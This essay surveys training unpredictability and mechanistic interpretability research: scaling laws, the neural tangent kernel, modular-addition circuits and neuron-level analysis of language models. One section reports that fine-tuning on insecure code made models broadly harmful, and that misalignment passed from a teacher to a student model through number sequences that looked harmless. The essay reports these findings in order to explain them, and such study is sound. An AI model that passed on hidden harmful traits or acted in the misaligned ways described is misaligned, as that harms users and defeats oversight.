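Stein and Raidl analyse training as a *dynamical system*, a system whose state changes over time according to a rule. The weights are the state, the update rule changes them, and the training data is treated as the environment. Stein and Raidl then look for features that make complex systems in nature hard to understand.

One of these is sensitivity to the starting state. Their example from biology is a simple model of a population, in which $x_n$ is its size in generation $n$ as a fraction of the maximum:

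$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n)$$

A population that starts at 0.51 is at about 0.53 after ten generations. One that starts at 0.52 is at about 0.996.

The two-weight network from earlier shows several kinds of dependence on the start. Its output is $w_2w_1x$, and the input and target are both 1. If training takes very small steps, the weights change at these rates:

$$\frac{dw_1}{d\tau} = (1-w_1w_2)\,w_2 \qquad\qquad \frac{dw_2}{d\tau} = (1-w_1w_2)\,w_1$$

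Here $\tau$ is training time, the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. Multiplying the first equation by $w_1$ and the second by $w_2$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ always grow at the same rate and their difference never changes:

$$w_1^2 - w_2^2 = \text{constant}$$

Training ends when $w_1w_2 = 1$. Together, these two equations give the end point for almost any start, without any training:

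| Starting weights | Constant | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1) | 3.99 | (2.06, 0.49) |
| (0.1, 2) | −3.99 | (0.49, 2.06) |
| (0.1, −0.099) | 0.0002 | (1.00, 1.00) |
| (0.1, −0.101) | −0.0002 | (−1.00, −1.00) |

All four networks return their input unchanged, so nobody could tell them apart by testing them, yet their wiring differs. The last two rows also show true sensitivity to the starting weights. The two networks start with a difference of only 0.002 in one weight, but one ends with two positive weights and the other with two negative ones. They resemble Stein and Raidl's example of a ball on the peak of a roof, where a tiny displacement decides which side it rolls down.

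The step size also affects the finished network. With the learning rate of 0.1 used earlier, training from (2, 0.1) ends at about (2.05, 0.49) instead of (2.06, 0.49).

Averaging the first two networks gives weights of about 1.27 and 1.27, an output of 1.62 and a loss of 0.19, although both original networks had a loss of zero. Kwok and colleagues used this kind of test, among others, to measure how far two runs had diverged. They mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions and checked whether the loss rose in between. They also compared networks after matching up their units, because two networks can be identical except for the order in which their units are listed.

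The finding that sensitivity to data order fades during training may explain why averaging the weights of two midtraining runs worked so well for Olmo 3. Both runs started from the same network, which had already trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. By then, changing the order of the data presumably no longer made the runs differ enough for averaging to fail.

For large networks, Stein and Raidl consider the exact starting values less important than the distribution from which the program draws them. If that distribution is badly chosen, many units can become *saturated*, meaning that their sums fall where the function $\sigma$ is nearly flat. A small change in a weight then hardly affects the output, so the weight's slope is close to zero and training barely changes it. In one experiment they cite, two distributions with the same shape but different spread led to error rates on new examples that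 differed by up to 12 percentage points.

This fits what Kwok and colleagues found. The distribution can determine whether a network learns and how well, while the particular numbers drawn from it help determine which of many possible networks training produces.

### Why full access is not enough

Stein and Raidl also borrow the idea of feedback from the study of complex systems. Each weight's update depends on the other weights, and they suggest that this may be why researchers have struggled to find a usable theory of how the weights of realistic networks change. Researchers instead generalise from experiments, which brings in the ordinary problems of statistics. They may favour the result they hope for, or use tests whose assumptions don't hold.

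The two-weight network also has feedback, but a line of algebra gives its end point, so feedback alone can't make training unpredictable. The number of weights, the functions between layers and the variety of the data must also matter. Nobody has found enough constants of this kind to determine the outcome for a realistic network.

Training data can also have surprising effects. In a 2009 experiment that Stein and Raidl describe, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Its performance on new shapes depended on whether it trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and on when it switched to harder shapes. In a 2017 experiment, Koh and Liang altered one training image so slightly that someone inspecting every image by eye would not have noticed. The retrained network gave a different answer for 16 of 30 test images. They designed the change to have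 this effect, so an accidental change of the same size would probably do much less.

Researchers in such cases lack *pragmatic understanding*, the ability to foresee the main consequences of a set-up without doing the exact calculation and to use that foresight to get the result they want. An experienced cook has it for recipes. Stein and Raidl argue that a researcher with the algorithm, settings, data and source code has a completely accurate description of how the weights will change, but usually still can't foresee what a new way of choosing the starting weights will do.

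Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because a network without these sensitivities would not learn in the same way. Sensitivity to the data, for instance, lets a network learn different things from different data. But the argument doesn't show how much of the opacity is permanent. It rests partly on the present shortage of good guidelines, and the guidelines could improve. Stein and Raidl themselves see promise in describing training at a coarser level than individual weights, and researchers have had some success at that level.

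### Forecasting the loss

A language model's average loss is much easier to forecast than its weights. *Algorithmic progress in language models* builds on a *scaling law* that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. It relates the loss $L$ to the number of weights $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find all five constants by training many smaller models and fitting the formula to their losses. Hoffmann and colleagues' values were roughly $E = 1.69$, $A = 406$, $B = 411$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

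$$L \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936$$

Doubling the data would shrink the last term by 18 percent and lower the loss by about 0.03. The next doubling would lower it by less. Before paying for the full run, a developer can use such a formula to decide how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more data.

The constants apply to one kind of model trained in one way on one kind of text. Instella's final loss of about 1.7, for example, is almost at Hoffmann and colleagues' floor, even though Instella has only 16 billion weights. The two numbers are compatible because the models trained on different text and divided it into tokens differently. The constants come from networks that people have already trained and measured, so the forecast relies on experience with similar processes. Someone who had only the code and the data for a single run could not work out the constants from them.

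A forecast of the loss also leaves out most of what people want to know about a model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that the loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

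The same pattern appears among models whose weights are public. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that at a fixed pretraining loss, reasoning models' scores on a capabilities index rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading commercial models.

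The loss also doesn't show which abilities a model will have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Researchers might use a scaling law to forecast that the loss will fall from 1.94 to 1.91 and still not know whether the improvement will come from better spelling, better arithmetic or something nobody has thought to test.

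### When the trend changed

In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), giving outsiders a rare chance to check how steady such trends are. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers use pretraining loss in shared safety standards. He describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a network to predict a very large body of text.

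Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the right token therefore grew by about 2 percent a year before the break and about 17 percent a year after it. From February to November, the old trend would have predicted a fall in loss of less than 0.02, but the new trend line fell by nearly 0.12.

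In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research in one model around March 2026 and followed this with several larger runs. The commenter did not claim to know this was true, but considered it the leading explanation. The explanation relies on public remarks and outside estimates of how long large runs take.

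The measurements may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. The change came well before 2026, so it can't explain the break, but it could distort the slope of the earlier line and therefore the ratio of seven. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole graph might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample was small.

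If gw is right, the acceleration doesn't contradict the scaling law, which has no term for the date. The law relates loss to weights and data for a fixed recipe. A line through successive models also reflects how quickly a company changes its recipe and how much it spends. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tries to separate these influences by estimating how efficiently newer models use their weights and data. Such a trend can break whenever people start changing the process in a new way, and knowing how any one earlier model was built would not have revealed when that would happen.

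### Networks of infinite width

In one special case, where the number of units in each layer goes to infinity, mathematicians can predict a trained network from its recipe without using results from smaller training runs.

The two-weight network again provides a starting point. Its output $y$ approaches the target at a rate proportional to the remaining error:

$$\frac{dy}{d\tau} = -K\,(y-1), \qquad K = w_1^2 + w_2^2$$

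If $K$ stayed constant, the error would shrink exponentially, and a single formula would give the output at any time:

$$y(\tau) - 1 = (y(0)-1)\,e^{-K\tau}$$

But the weights change, so $K$ changes too. When they start at (2, 0.1), $K$ rises only from 4.01 to 4.46. When they start at (0.1, 0.1), it rises a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2, so the formula is useless there.

Now put $n$ units side by side, and divide their combined output by $\sqrt{n}$ to keep it at a reasonable size:

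$$y = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,(a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_nb_n)\,x$$

Each unit has one incoming weight $a_i$ and one outgoing weight $b_i$. With an input of 1, $K$ is the average of $a_i^2 + b_i^2$ over all the units. If $n$ is large, this average is almost the same whatever random numbers the program draws. The correction to the output is also spread across all the units, so each weight changes by only roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about a thousandth with a million units. In the limit of infinite $n$, $K$ doesn't change at all, and the formula is exact.

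Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that something similar holds for networks with several layers and a function $\sigma$ in each unit. With many training examples, $K$ becomes a table, called the *neural tangent kernel*, with an entry for every pair of examples. Each entry measures how much a small update on one example would change the output for the other. From this table and the targets, a mathematician can calculate the fully trained network's answer to a new input, apart from a random contribution from the starting weights. The theory also gives the spread of that contribution.

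Someone with only the recipe would want this kind of knowledge, but the limit can be solved exactly because it leaves out much of what happens in real training. Each weight barely moves, so the hidden units still respond to inputs almost exactly as they did at random initialisation, and training only adjusts how the network combines those responses. In a network of realistic size, the hidden units change a great deal, and researchers who examine the insides of networks find that many units come to respond to particular patterns in the data. A network at this limit would also gain little from pretraining, because it would have no new internal patterns to carry over to the next task.

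Other ways of taking the limit let the hidden units change, but their equations generally have no such simple solution. The table is also impractical for a language model, because it would need a row and a column for each of trillions of tokens, and filling it in would be far more work than training the network.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can be hard to predict, even though it starts from a working model and usually involves a small, well-defined set of examples. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that it can have effects far outside those examples. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned safety-trained language models on replies containing computer code with security flaws. The resulting models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues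 called this *emergent misalignment*. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights.

In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. Programming exercises in general therefore weren't the cause, and flawed code wasn't enough without a certain kind of request surrounding it.

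This result has two possible explanations, both proposed after it was observed. In one, the flawed code suggests what kind of assistant would write it. A helpful assistant would supply flawed code if a user asked for it to teach a class. If the user simply asks for working code, the flaws fit better with an assistant that doesn't care about harming people, and fine-tuning may make the model more like that assistant in every conversation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. The update rule and the training examples give no obvious reason to expect the effect, because the loss measures only how well the model predicts the sample replies, not how it behaves elsewhere.

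*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a later experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same insecure code to make a misaligned "teacher". The teacher then wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded every sequence that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 187, the section of California's penal code on murder. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a "student" model misaligned, although a person who read all of them would have seen only harmless numbers.

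A short calculation suggests how this is possible if the teacher and the student began as copies of the same network. Let $d$ be the small change in weights that made the teacher, and $g$ the list of slopes of the network's output for some input, one for each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $g\cdot d$, the sum of each slope times the matching change. If the student trains to close that gap, using the squared error, its weights move by

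$$\Delta w = \eta\,(g\cdot d)\,g$$

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

$$\Delta w\cdot d = \eta\,(g\cdot d)^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. Imitating the teacher on numbers can therefore move the student's weights towards the teacher's, including those that affect its answers to ordinary questions.

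This is a real but limited prediction from the process. It holds only for small changes and a shared start, and it covers the direction in which the student will move, but not how far it will go or how its behaviour will change. It also requires knowing how the teacher was made. Someone whose records began with the filtered numbers, after the teacher had been made, would have no reason to suspect anything.

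### Is there a shortcut at all?

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who studies very simple programs, thinks such difficulties have a deeper cause. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less work than following it step by step. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he argues that training succeeds by drawing on such processes. In his view, training finds some complicated computation that "just happens to achieve the right results", rather than assembling a mechanism piece by piece as an engineer would. If he is right, people shouldn't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained network does.

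Wolfram's evidence comes mostly from systems small enough to draw. One is a *cellular automaton*, a row of coloured cells that are all updated at each step by a fixed rule. Each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, so with three colours the rule has 27 cases. Wolfram wanted a rule whose pattern would last exactly 40 steps before dying out. He changed one case at a time at random and discarded changes that took the pattern further from that goal. Different sequences of random changes led to quite different rules that met the goal, and none of them seemed to work in a way that an engineer might have designed.

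Wolfram got similar results from grids in which each cell can follow its own rule. To make a pattern last 50 steps, a person can put a single instance of one rule in the right place. Random changes normally missed this simple solution and found messier ones. Wolfram also trained such a grid to compute a numerical function by trying 50,000 random changes. The finished grid did what he wanted, but he could not identify a mechanism in it.

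The predictable cases limit the scope of this claim. The result of training can be calculated from one constant for the two-weight network and from a formula for infinitely wide networks. Researchers can also use scaling laws to forecast a large run's average loss from much smaller runs. Wolfram can accept all of these cases because he allows for "pockets" of reducibility, but then his thesis doesn't predict much until someone can say where the pockets are and how large. An irreducible process can also be predictable in some respects. A physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, and similarly the average loss could be predictable even if the individual weights were not.

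One of Wolfram's own examples suggests the opposite. When he replaced random changes with the best available change at each step, and started from a uniform grid, the method found a slow but "mechanical" solution to the lifetime problem. On the harder task of learning a function, the same method got stuck from almost any start. Whether a search produces something orderly evidently depends on the problem, the starting point and how the search moves, all of which people can choose when building the system.

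Wolfram infers irreducibility largely from how complicated his pictures look and from the absence of any mechanism he can identify. This does not prove that no shortcut exists, because a proof would have to rule out methods nobody has thought of. Similarly, emergent misalignment shows the limits of what people could foresee in 2025, but a better theory might have predicted it from the training data and the starting model. Even if no such theory is possible, people may still be able to understand the network that training produces. Thompson could not have predicted his circuit from his genetic algorithm, but he and Layzell later worked out much of how the finished circuit operated.

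## What has been learned by taking finished networks apart

A trained network is easier to take apart than Thompson's chip because researchers can read every number inside it while it runs, change any of them and run it again. This work, called *mechanistic interpretability*, provides the best evidence on whether trained networks are impossible to understand in principle or just not yet understood. Researchers have worked out nearly everything about one small network.

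### A network that adds with sines and cosines

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add two numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17. The network was a small transformer, the type that language models use, with 512 neurons in its main layer and about 227,000 weights. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those, but it didn't begin to get new pairs right until after about 10,000 updates, a sudden change called grokking.

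The inputs were 113 arbitrary symbols, and nothing marked 50 as close to 51. Nanda found that training had arranged these symbols around circles. For a frequency $k$, the network represented the number $a$ by the cosine and sine of the angle $w_ka$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding one to a number therefore moves it $k/113$ of the way round the circle. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

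With $k = 14$, the number 50 is at 700/113 turns, which is six full turns and another 70.1°. The number 80 is at 328.1°. Their cosines are 0.341 and 0.849, and their sines are 0.940 and −0.528. The network combines these four values using the identities taught in school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb = 0.341\times0.849 + 0.940\times0.528 \approx 0.79$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb = 0.940\times0.849 - 0.341\times0.528 \approx 0.62$$

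These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, the angle at which 17 lies on the same circle. The network then gives every possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 when $c$ is correct.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer, 17, from some wrong ones. Eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn, so 9 and 25 lie next to 17 on that circle and each score 0.998. The other frequencies together separate them more clearly. At frequency 35, for example, 9 scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 9 scores about 1.4.

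Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with formulas based on it. Replacing the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines cut the loss on pairs outside the training set from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$. Replacing the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using one frequency, raised the loss by 3 percent and changed no answers. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, but deleting everything else cut the loss by 70 percent. When they blocked the ten signals (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) through which the neurons affect the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from a uniform guess.

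A wrong account would have difficulty passing these tests. Some of them also improved the network, so much of what the formulas leave out seems to be noise. The account isn't quite complete, since a single frequency did not describe the other 79 neurons as well.

Understanding the finished network also reduced the learning opacity, because it helped to explain the training. Nanda and colleagues went back through the training run and measured how well the network performed with only the five frequencies, and how well it performed without them. For about the first 1,400 updates, the network only memorised. The trigonometric procedure then built up steadily until about update 9,400, with almost no visible effect on the answers to new pairs. The sudden improvement came afterwards, when the steady shrinking of the weights removed the memorised answers. But the measurements depend on knowing which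 five frequencies the network ends up with, and they had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come.

### One procedure or several?

A similar network might not work in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that small changes in design led to different procedures. They called the trigonometric procedure the Clock. Networks with a simplified attention step (the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens) seemed to use another, the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle.

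On a clock face, the midpoint between two numbers can be used to find their sum. The midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. For 7 and 11, which also make 6 on a clock, it lies towards 9. Every pair with a sum of 6 has its midpoint on the line through 3 and 9, so identifying the line gives the sum. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always at the centre. This is true of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 percent. A formula based on the Pizza explained 99 percent of the variation in that network's output scores, against 75 percent for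 the Clock formula.

Two later papers with some authors in common argued that the procedures are the same after all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets people find a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. This doesn't work directly for 113, which is prime, but the networks do something similar. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. At frequency 14, the group around 17 includes 1, 9, 25 and 33. The other frequencies give different groups, and only the right answer belongs to all of them. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only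 with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found about that many in networks of several designs.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The inputs to the neurons of one frequency formed the same flat disc in both networks. They concluded that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. A network that received the two numbers side by side formed a doughnut-shaped surface instead, and the disc is a kind of projection of that surface.

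The disagreement is partly about whether networks that follow the same plan with different steps are using the same procedure. Nobody disputes that the networks use circles and several frequencies. But an account can evidently pass strict tests and still need its details revised. McCracken and colleagues also list things they can't explain, such as why networks that learn their own codes for the input numbers use only a few frequencies when one-layer networks with fixed codes use all of them.

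Competing explanations of how a network works could be a bigger problem for larger networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained small networks to act as logic gates, then counted the circuits inside them that could perform this function and the ways of interpreting each circuit. The paper reports that the number of possible interpretations of a single circuit grows exponentially with the circuit's size.

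A network can look messy only because researchers are using the wrong tool. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a network trained to multiply modulo 113 is simple once the numbers are in the right order. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime had found dozens of frequencies mixed together and suggested that multiplication needed a less interpretable method than addition. But every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 is $3^2$ and 27 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5 = 243$, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. When the numbers were arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to be multiplying by adding exponents.

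### Tracing a computation in a large model

Nobody could study a language model by hand, one neuron at a time, as Nanda had studied the addition network. For years, researchers also doubted that neurons were the right parts to study, because one neuron often responded to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many neurons.

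Two neurons can hold three concepts in this way, using the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows in a plane, 120° apart. The first neuron is active for all three concepts, so it seems to have no single meaning. But a later unit can detect one concept by multiplying each neuron's activity by the corresponding number in that concept's pattern and adding the results. The total is 1 if the concept is present and −0.5 if either of the others is. This works as long as the concepts seldom occur together.

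A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo such packing. It rewrites the activity $x$ at some point in the model as a sum of patterns,

$$x \approx f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + f_3d_3 + \dots$$

and its training penalises it for using many of them at once. The patterns $d_i$, called *features*, can number in the millions, but only a few have a strength $f_i$ above zero for any one token. People then try to name each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

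Anthropic (2025) used closely related features to trace whole computations in an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features affected which others on one prompt. The researchers replace parts of the model with a network of features and hold the attention pattern fixed, so that one feature's effect on the next is its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. For example, a feature with strength 2 and a connection weight of 0.4 contributes 0.8. They then remove the small contributions and group the remaining features.

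In one prompt, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that make the names of capital cities more likely. Both groups fed into features for saying "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had identified the state as an intermediate step, although it never wrote the state's name. The graph also showed a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, which may come from the two cities often appearing together in text.

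The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those explanations were incomplete, because the features don't reproduce all of the model's activity, and the method holds the attention pattern fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

Sparse autoencoders had known weaknesses by then. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that putting one into a language model usually made the model perform no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that sparse autoencoders were worse than much simpler classifiers at detecting harmful requests of a new kind, and moved its effort elsewhere. Other researchers trained two sparse autoencoders on the same model from different random starts and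 found they shared only about 30 percent of their features. If the features were simply the model's own parts, the autoencoder's starting weights shouldn't matter so much.

Researchers can also change how a network is trained so that the result is easier to understand. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, leaving each neuron with few connections. One model had learned to close a quotation in Python code with the same kind of mark that opened it. It relies mainly on two neurons. One detects any quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step then copies the type to the end of the quotation. The model could still do the task when the researchers deleted everything else, but failed when they deleted these few connections. Such models need 100 to 1,000 times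 as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability. They show that training can produce a language model people can understand, but they don't make the models already in use easier to understand.

### What single neurons do

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can describe a model's computations using its own neurons, with as few parts as they would need using sparse autoencoder features. If so, they can build attribution graphs without a second network.

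The boldest version came in October from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata helped to find the circuit that first persuaded many researchers of superposition, and now thinks they misread it. A neuron's activity in a language model can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign, or *pole*, separately. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure, though it used an older model and weaker tools.

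Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have a history that connects them. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", later the abbreviation "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it a random mixture. In this case, a record of how the network was built helps explain its wiring, provided the record includes checkpoints.

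The 90 percent is a rough figure from an informal essay. It depends on how much weak activity a researcher ignores and on what counts as one job. Because it counts poles, even a neuron that is tidy on both sides may have two different jobs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a different Qwen model more systematically. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated jobs.

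They also found that the model barely used most of its neurons on any one token. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent in the groups they studied raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a LessWrong post by inneratom-ai (2026), extended this test to 23 open models and found a less encouraging trend. For the same rise in loss, the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models needs 37.9 percent of its neurons on each token and the largest needs 21.5 percent. But the largest has far more neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post's title is stronger than its evidence, since a model can use many neurons that each have one clear job. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90 percent claim but plans to do so next.

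Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, looked at what neurons add to a model's output rather than at what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron look unrelated, but its effect is the same each time. The finding is narrower than Cammarata's claim, because a neuron that contributes one concept at a time could still contribute quite different concepts on different occasions.

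These findings make superposition a much weaker reason for pessimism. If most neurons are readable, researchers can start from the model's own parts, and two teams studying the same model will at least be studying the same things. They can't yet explain how hundreds of thousands of readable neurons combine to produce an argument or a plan. Neurons are also only part of a transformer, and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects attention to need a different tool (The Cognitive Revolution, *Thinking in Silico*). All this evidence comes from models with public weights. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the same techniques work on models whose designs are secret.

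Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that chosen neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose, but can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model. Earlier, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to read off concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including some that never appear in its output. They describe these concepts as a small set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing, which their method doesn't read.

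Even tests that directly change a network can mislead. Quanta Magazine reports that when researchers switch off one part of a language model, other parts sometimes take over its function, so a part the model normally relies on can look unimportant. Researchers have also changed a model's knowledge of a concept by editing a different place from where they had strong evidence it was stored.

### Can an account be short and still work?

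Lillicrap and Kording think there may be a permanent limit to how well people can understand networks, at least those with broad abilities. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has such a list for Go, and any book of advice, however long, leaves out rules that matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording argue that to perform well, a network has to reflect the complexity of its task, whether that is playing Go or coping with the everyday world. So a description short enough for a person to grasp would leave out too much to work.

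These findings also suggest that a network may not have a simple large-scale description like the temperature and pressure of a gas. Atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron in a brain may differ from all the others and carry the effects of experiences going back to birth.

This is a good argument against a short account of everything a language model does, but a much weaker one against a long account that is easy to consult. Nobody can work out the positions of the world's towns from a few principles, but anyone can look one up in an atlas and understand how the atlas works. Similarly, a model's facts may be incompressible while its methods for retrieving and combining them are fairly few. In the Dallas example, the link between Dallas and Texas is an arbitrary fact, but the two steps from a city to its state and then to the state's capital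 could work for any American city. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

An atlas of a large model would still be too long for people to use unaided. The largest Gemma 3 model uses 286,000 neurons on a single token, and reading their descriptions at ten seconds each would take 33 days without a break. AI systems would have to do most of the reading, as they already do at Goodfire, and people would rely on their summaries. Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019 that future AI might understand networks that humans never could. They also wrote that people might turn out to be able to understand a trained network, and suggested that if this was impossible, researchers should look for a proof.

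### When finding the mechanism is a hard computation

The closest results to such a proof come from complexity theory, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose a researcher wants the smallest part of a network that produces a certain behaviour without help from the rest. With 100 components there are $2^{100}$ possible selections, or about $10^{30}$, which is far too many to try. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in 2025 that, on standard assumptions, many versions of this problem are intractable in the worst case even with cleverer methods, and that settling for an approximate answer often doesn't help.

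The reason is that a network can contain any logical puzzle. Units like the earlier "and" and "or" examples can be combined into any logic circuit, and *Hard to Explain* (2024) uses the fact that such a circuit can be quickly translated into a neural network. For example, a network could take a school timetable as input and output 1 only if no teacher has two classes at once and every class has a room. Given an empty timetable, it would output 0. A researcher might reasonably ask for the smallest change to that input that would change the output. Finding it means solving the timetable, and nobody knows a fast method that works for all such puzzles. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows that this question is hard in this sense even for networks of a few layers.

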